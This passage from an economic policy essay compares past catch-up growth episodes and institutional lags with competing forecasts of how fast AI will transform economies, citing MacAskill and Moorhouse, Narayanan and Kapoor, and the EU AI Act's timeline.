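Japan, France and Germany stopped gaining on the United States at about three quarters of its income, as Abramovitz's theory would predict, since they had less technology left to copy. Running out of technology to copy cannot explain why growth also slowed in Malaysia and Thailand, which still had plenty left to copy when the Asian financial crisis struck in 1997. Malaysia's growth fell from 6.4 percent a year in 1988–1997 to 3 percent in 1999–2010, and Thailand's fell from 7.2 to 3.4 percent.

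### What each society copied

| Episode | What it could copy | What it had to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1830–1900 | Very little | Factory towns and their sewers |
| Meiji Japan | Western machines, schools and laws | How to retire the samurai |
| Soviet Union, 1928–1940 | American steel and car plants | Planning a whole economy |
| American war production | Its own mass production | Mainly the atomic bomb |
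| Western Europe and Japan after 1945 | American technology and management | How to share the losses of war |
| South Korea and Taiwan | Japanese industry and export policy | How to make firms earn their support |
| Gulf states | Foreign oil companies' methods | How to distribute the income |
| China since 1978 | Its richer neighbours' factories | How to leave a planned economy |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Earlier vaccine research | The first approved mRNA vaccines |

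Income doubled fastest in postwar Japan and South Korea, which had working models to copy, and most slowly in Britain, which had none. The American war economy and the vaccine makers did new things quickly, but only for a few years at most and with goals that anyone could check by seeing whether a plane flew or counting how many people in a trial fell ill.

### Central direction

Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, argues that central direction works well for copying technology but hinders invention. Officials can judge a factory that uses a well-understood technology by comparing it with others, and they can punish poor managers. With a new technology they have no benchmark, and the knowledge they need is scattered among people trying different things.

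Frey's main example is Japan. By 1980 its carworkers were 17 percent more productive than American ones, helped by close ties between firms and their suppliers. About two thirds of Japanese research went into improving processes, while American firms concentrated on new products. Frey says the ties between firms and suppliers kept new firms out when computing shifted from hardware to software. The United States had meanwhile forced IBM to sell its software separately from its machines and broken up the telephone company AT&T, so start-ups could enter. He makes a similar argument about Western Europe, which had run out of American technology to copy by the 1970s, and about the Soviet computer industry.

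These countries had other problems too. Japan's property and share prices collapsed around 1990, and its workforce began to shrink. The American government paid for much of the early research behind computers and the internet. In the atomic bomb and vaccine programmes, it chose the goal and funded the work, but several teams tried different methods. Government funding therefore seems less harmful to invention than officials choosing a single method or protecting a single firm.

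Frey applies the argument to AI and warns against leaving it to a few "national champions". Part of his evidence, that language models scored only about 5 percent on the ARC reasoning benchmark despite growing 10,000-fold, is out of date. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent on the first version of that test. The rise shows that a few very large companies can make rapid progress, but it is weak evidence about what a protected monopoly would achieve, because those companies were competing with one another and did not rely on scale alone.

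### Whether anyone can be a follower of AI

The fastest-growing countries knew where they were heading, could hire foreign experts and study other countries' mistakes, and could sell to richer customers. A society at an AI-driven frontier would have none of these advantages, so the experience of those countries may be a poor guide to how it would cope.

Countries that copied existing technology knew only roughly what they were aiming for. The Meiji government had seen Western factories and parliaments, but it had no Western example of how to abolish the samurai class. China had no example of how to free prices while keeping its plan. However, both governments had evidence that the kind of economy they wanted could work. Nobody has yet seen a society in which AI does most paid work, so no government can point to one that has found a good way to share the income. This objection still applies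 to every country, because even one that buys its AI abroad has no such society to imitate. The examples of the war and the vaccines do not remove it, since adjusting to AI has no single goal whose achievement people could check, as they could check the results of a vaccine trial.

Most countries and firms will use AI that others have developed, so they can hire people who know it and copy other countries' rules. Abramovitz noted that technologies requiring great scale favour large countries, and few countries will probably lead in advanced AI because it costs so much to develop. But followers can learn from a leader's mistakes only if the leader makes them first. If a new AI system reaches most countries within months, followers will suffer its harms before anyone has found a remedy.

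Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, distinguish between what AI can do, its use in the economy and the transformation of society. If years separate these stages, followers may have time to watch and learn. But they note that some credible forecasters expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years, which could be too soon for much of the preparation. The objection therefore holds for the leaders, and for followers it depends on how quickly harms appear after adoption. Even followers with time to learn may respond slowly. China had the example of London's deadly smog of 1952, yet its own fine-particle pollution fell steeply only after 2013.

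The lack of richer customers is the weakest objection, because it limits how fast a leader can grow more than how well it can cope. Britain and the United States also led without richer countries to sell to, and they grew steadily, though more slowly than the best followers. Followers may instead be hurt by a leader's exports, which can destroy their industries. Abramovitz gives the example of Ireland, where British factory-made cotton ruined the linen industry and jobs in Britain and America drew away young men. Countries that sell office services abroad could suffer similar losses if AI does that work more cheaply.

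Earlier societies at the technological frontier also offer some guidance on harms. In Britain, wages lagged behind output for decades, and many of the people who most needed sewers could not vote for them. This suggests watching for losses among people with little political power, but it does not show which remedies would suit AI. Britain is a closer comparison than South Korea for the countries leading in AI, although British towns had decades to find a remedy.

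## Forecasts of AI-driven change since 2025 and the historical comparison

Followers can learn from a leader's mistakes with AI only if AI's effects take years to reach them. Forecasters disagree about whether the change will take months or decades. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organization Forethought argue in detail that AI is likely to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

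### A century in a decade

To show what this would be like, they imagine that everything discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the decade after 1925. People would have walked on the moon in mid-1929. The first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Second World War would have lasted about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis, the thirteen-day standoff of 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba, would have lasted 31 hours. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the Americans would have taken a much riskier course.

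If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people would still need as long as before to think, learn and talk to one another, and many institutions work to fixed schedules. Their thought experiment therefore has another version, in which technology advances as it really did but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

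The American war economy somewhat supports this worry, since the government took ten weeks to order the removal of Japanese Americans, but the Supreme Court took almost three years to limit it.

### The assumption about research effort

Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that running an AI model of a given quality gets about ten times cheaper each year, while the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold. The number of AI researchers of a given ability could therefore grow 25-fold a year. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does little research, but it would add a great deal once AI did as much as people do.

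They estimate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold in ten years to produce a century of progress. In a simplified calculation, a century of research effort growing 4 percent a year adds up to about 1,260 years of research at today's level. Effort that doubled every year would pass that total within a decade, reaching about 1,480 years. In their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers, which is far more than required. Even when they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments, the scenario still meets it.

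The main assumption is that AI can replace human researchers and that a shortage of thinking is what holds research back. Where part of the work cannot be hurried, the gain is limited:

speed-up = 1 / (share of time that stays slow + remaining share / speed-up of the rest)

If a tenth of a project's time cannot be shortened, even infinitely fast thinking can make the project at most ten times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that drug trials and physical experiments will lag. But they argue that rapid progress in mathematics, computing and simulation could make up for this, and that AI could design much better experiments.

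The COVID-19 vaccines are a difficult case for that reply. Moderna had a design within two days, but the large trials did not show that the vaccines worked until ten months later, so an instant design would have saved only two days. A century of progress in mathematics would also disrupt people's lives less than the century in the thought experiment, when many of the shocks came from aircraft, bombs and contraceptives. The forecast is therefore more convincing for software than for the physical world, at least until robots can do much of the laboratory and factory work.

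### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its capabilities keep improving quickly. "Normal" does not mean minor, since they put AI in the same class as electricity. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference divide the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages:

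1. Researchers develop a capability, such as a language model.
2. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor.
3. Individuals start to use it, for example to make simple apps.
4. People and organizations change how they work, and governments may have to change the law.

Each stage has its own speed limit. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that the limits at the later stages lie outside the technology, so better AI does not remove them. American air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernizing it are obvious.

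They also argue that people confuse deployment with diffusion. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but those were curious early users, and it apparently took another year to reach 200 million. According to O'Reilly, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that almost a year after the company released models that reason at length before answering, under 1 percent of free users and under 7 percent of paying users used them daily.

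This example is also evidence against their view. They acknowledge that use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5, released in August 2025, began choosing the model automatically, so users did not have to learn anything. Some barriers to diffusion are therefore product faults that a company can fix in weeks, while others require a new law or a reorganized hospital.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified their view. In May 2026 they stressed that slow diffusion applies to jobs but not to misuse, because attackers can do harm without first reorganizing a company. Harms could therefore arrive faster than benefits. They also accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, with AI systems building better ones. In September 2026 Narayanan wrote that a fully closed loop of this kind could end human control over AI development and that governments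 should consider regulating it. He still doubts that it would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

Sarma and colleagues record the main reply to the historical argument. People had to rewire factories to use electricity, but a sufficiently capable AI system might adapt itself to an organization, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay its use. Competition between companies and between countries would add to the pressure to adopt it. If so, the decades that past technologies took would be a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread.

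A critic on the forum LessWrong argues in *ai is not normal technology* that gradual early effects do not prove that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

The reply is strong where the delay comes from a lack of skill. American factory owners needed decades to work out how to arrange a shop floor around electric motors, and an AI system that could plan the new layout might have saved much of that time. The reply is weaker where the delay comes from liability, licensing or people who stand to lose from the change, since these people can refuse the system's help. In lightly regulated industries, their refusal may not last long, because a new company with few staff and no old habits could take customers from firms that refuse to change.

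Sarma and colleagues doubt that current data can settle the matter. Both sides expect slow gains today, because even technologies that later transformed the economy started slowly.

### The pace so far

In a hypothetical case, the share of American firms using AI rises from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. If it keeps rising by four points every eight months, it will reach half in a little under five years. New technologies usually spread slowly at first and then faster, and on that kind of curve the rise from 5 to 50 percent would take about eight years. Electric motors took about twenty years, from around 1900, to go from 5 to 50 percent of the power used in American factories. This comparison makes AI adoption look faster than it is, because a firm can count as a user after adopting AI for one small task.

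Studies of productivity give mixed results. In one experiment that Sarma and colleagues describe, consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but worse work on tasks outside them. In another, from 2025, experienced programmers using AI took 19 percent longer, though they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The tools tested are now out of date, but Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that it was still unclear whether the people who use software were better off.

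AI has not caused mass unemployment either. Thompson, a journalist who finds the slow view persuasive on jobs but not on risks, notes that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, whose work once looked easy to automate. Sarma and colleagues cite research that found only minimal effects on the Danish labour market through early 2024. But averages for a whole country or occupation could hide losses among young people, who may be moving into other work, as they did when farming shrank, or missing out on the entry-level jobs where people learn a profession.

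The evidence on AI research itself is the most disputed. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, based on ratings by its own models. Narayanan replied that AI already wrote nearly all the code at many software companies, which had sped up only moderately.

For AI research to keep accelerating on its own, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the performance of AI software. Otherwise, each round of improvement is smaller than the one before, and the acceleration fades. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of a self-sustaining loop at roughly even. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarizes the evidence since then. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of the loop and concluded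 that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. The technology writer Ramez Naam saw no sign by September that progress was speeding up.

By contrast, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found in Anthropic's internal data that progress there had accelerated in late 2025. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this, because the data are private and the measure of capability is Anthropic's own. Even if METR is right, AI could have sped up research once without starting a self-sustaining feedback loop.

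### The speed of a law

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a government can take to respond to a known problem with AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. Apart from outright bans, its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Those duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but technical standards were late, and an amendment in July 2026 moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

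The delay from proposal to duties is therefore at least six and a half years, and more than seven for the later group. The harm was known by 2018, when Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned a recruiting tool that marked down women's applications, and counting from then the lag is at least nine years. It could be longer, since a duty reduces harm only once companies obey it. This is shorter than the 33 years between Chadwick's report and compulsory sanitation in Britain, but the technology changed faster than the law. The 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, and lawmakers had to add them during negotiations.

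The table compares these figures with those for past episodes. Its last column is based on the assumption that income would grow as fast as technology, which MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim.

| Measure | Past episodes | AI by late 2026 | A century in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years for income per person to double | 9 (postwar Japan, South Korea) | about 35 (United States, its usual rate) | 3.5 |
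| Years from a breakthrough to faster growth of the whole economy | about 60 (steam), several decades (electricity) | no clear effect 4 years after ChatGPT | under 10 |
| Institutional lag in years | 12 (GI Bill), about 40 (British towns) | at least 9 (EU AI Act) | 9 years would see 90 years of new technology |

So far AI has changed the economy no faster than past technologies did, and no past society has changed nearly as fast as the speed shown in the last column.

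### Differences that remain

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, lists seven upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and argues that societies eventually absorbed all of them through new norms and institutions. He suggests that AI will have broken this pattern if it overwhelms labour markets, schools and the law within months, but not if they adapt within years. By that test the pattern still holds. But his list includes the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, so a society can eventually absorb a shock and still have coped badly, judged by deaths. AI also differs from the past cases in several ways besides the lack of a richer country to copy.

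Most of those countries changed while much of the world around them stayed stable. Western Europe rebuilt with American goods, and South Korea sold its exports to American shoppers. AI could reach every country at nearly the same time. The closest precedent is the COVID-19 pandemic, when rich countries took most of the early vaccines, which suggests that outside help is least reliable when everyone needs it. But countries also learned from one another within weeks, for example from the British trial that found that a cheap steroid saved lives. The comparison holds for only a few years, because most workers returned to the same kinds of jobs afterwards.

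No past society has had to cope with most people's work losing its value. The samurai, whom the Meiji government bought out or hired, come closest, but they were only about 5 percent of the population and the state needed administrators. In the Gulf states, the oil industry needed little labour from citizens, who still lived well, but migrants did much of the other work. These cases show that people can keep an income after losing their economic role if a government has reason to fear or favour them, but not how a country would manage if nearly everyone lost that role. Narayanan doubts that this will happen because he expects people to keep the tasks that are hard to specify.

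Private companies, not governments, decide how fast AI advances. Mill owners also set the pace of change in Britain's industrial towns, and public health measures came decades later. This is a close parallel for the harm to bystanders, but thousands of mills competed, so no small group could have slowed them, whereas only a few companies lead in AI. In that way they resemble the foreign oil companies that ran the Gulf's fields until governments took them over in the 1970s. Those governments had the advantage that an oil field cannot move abroad. OpenAI has said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, but a company can abandon a position more easily than a parliament can repeal a law.

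Unlike the American war effort, adjustment to AI has no clear goal or end date. The closest parallel is China's reforms after 1978, which proceeded through local trials. Such trials could suit schools or job programmes, where a town can try a policy and compare its results with its neighbours'. They suit AI systems less well, because those cross borders easily. Trials are also slow, as household farming took about five years to spread from Xiaogang to nearly all of China. If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, five years would bring fifty years of new technology.

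AI might help governments cope by drafting rules, forecasting the effects of a policy or inspecting companies. MacAskill and Moorhouse want these tools built before they are needed, but they still expect the speed of human thought and fixed schedules to limit how fast good decisions can be made. Vickers and Ziebarth argue that governments always improvise, because nobody can foresee what a new technology will require. American disability insurance, for example, became one of the main supports for people hurt by the decline of manufacturing, though Congress had created it for another purpose. Better forecasts might make governments less dependent on this kind of luck.

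Meiji Japan's translation programme is the closest precedent for using AI to spread knowledge. It gave officials and engineers access to knowledge they had lacked, and exports of manufactured goods began to grow rapidly within about two decades. AI could similarly shorten delays caused by ignorance. It would help less where the people in charge already know about the harm. For example, reports of hunger reached Moscow after the harvest of 1931, but the Soviet government kept demanding grain.
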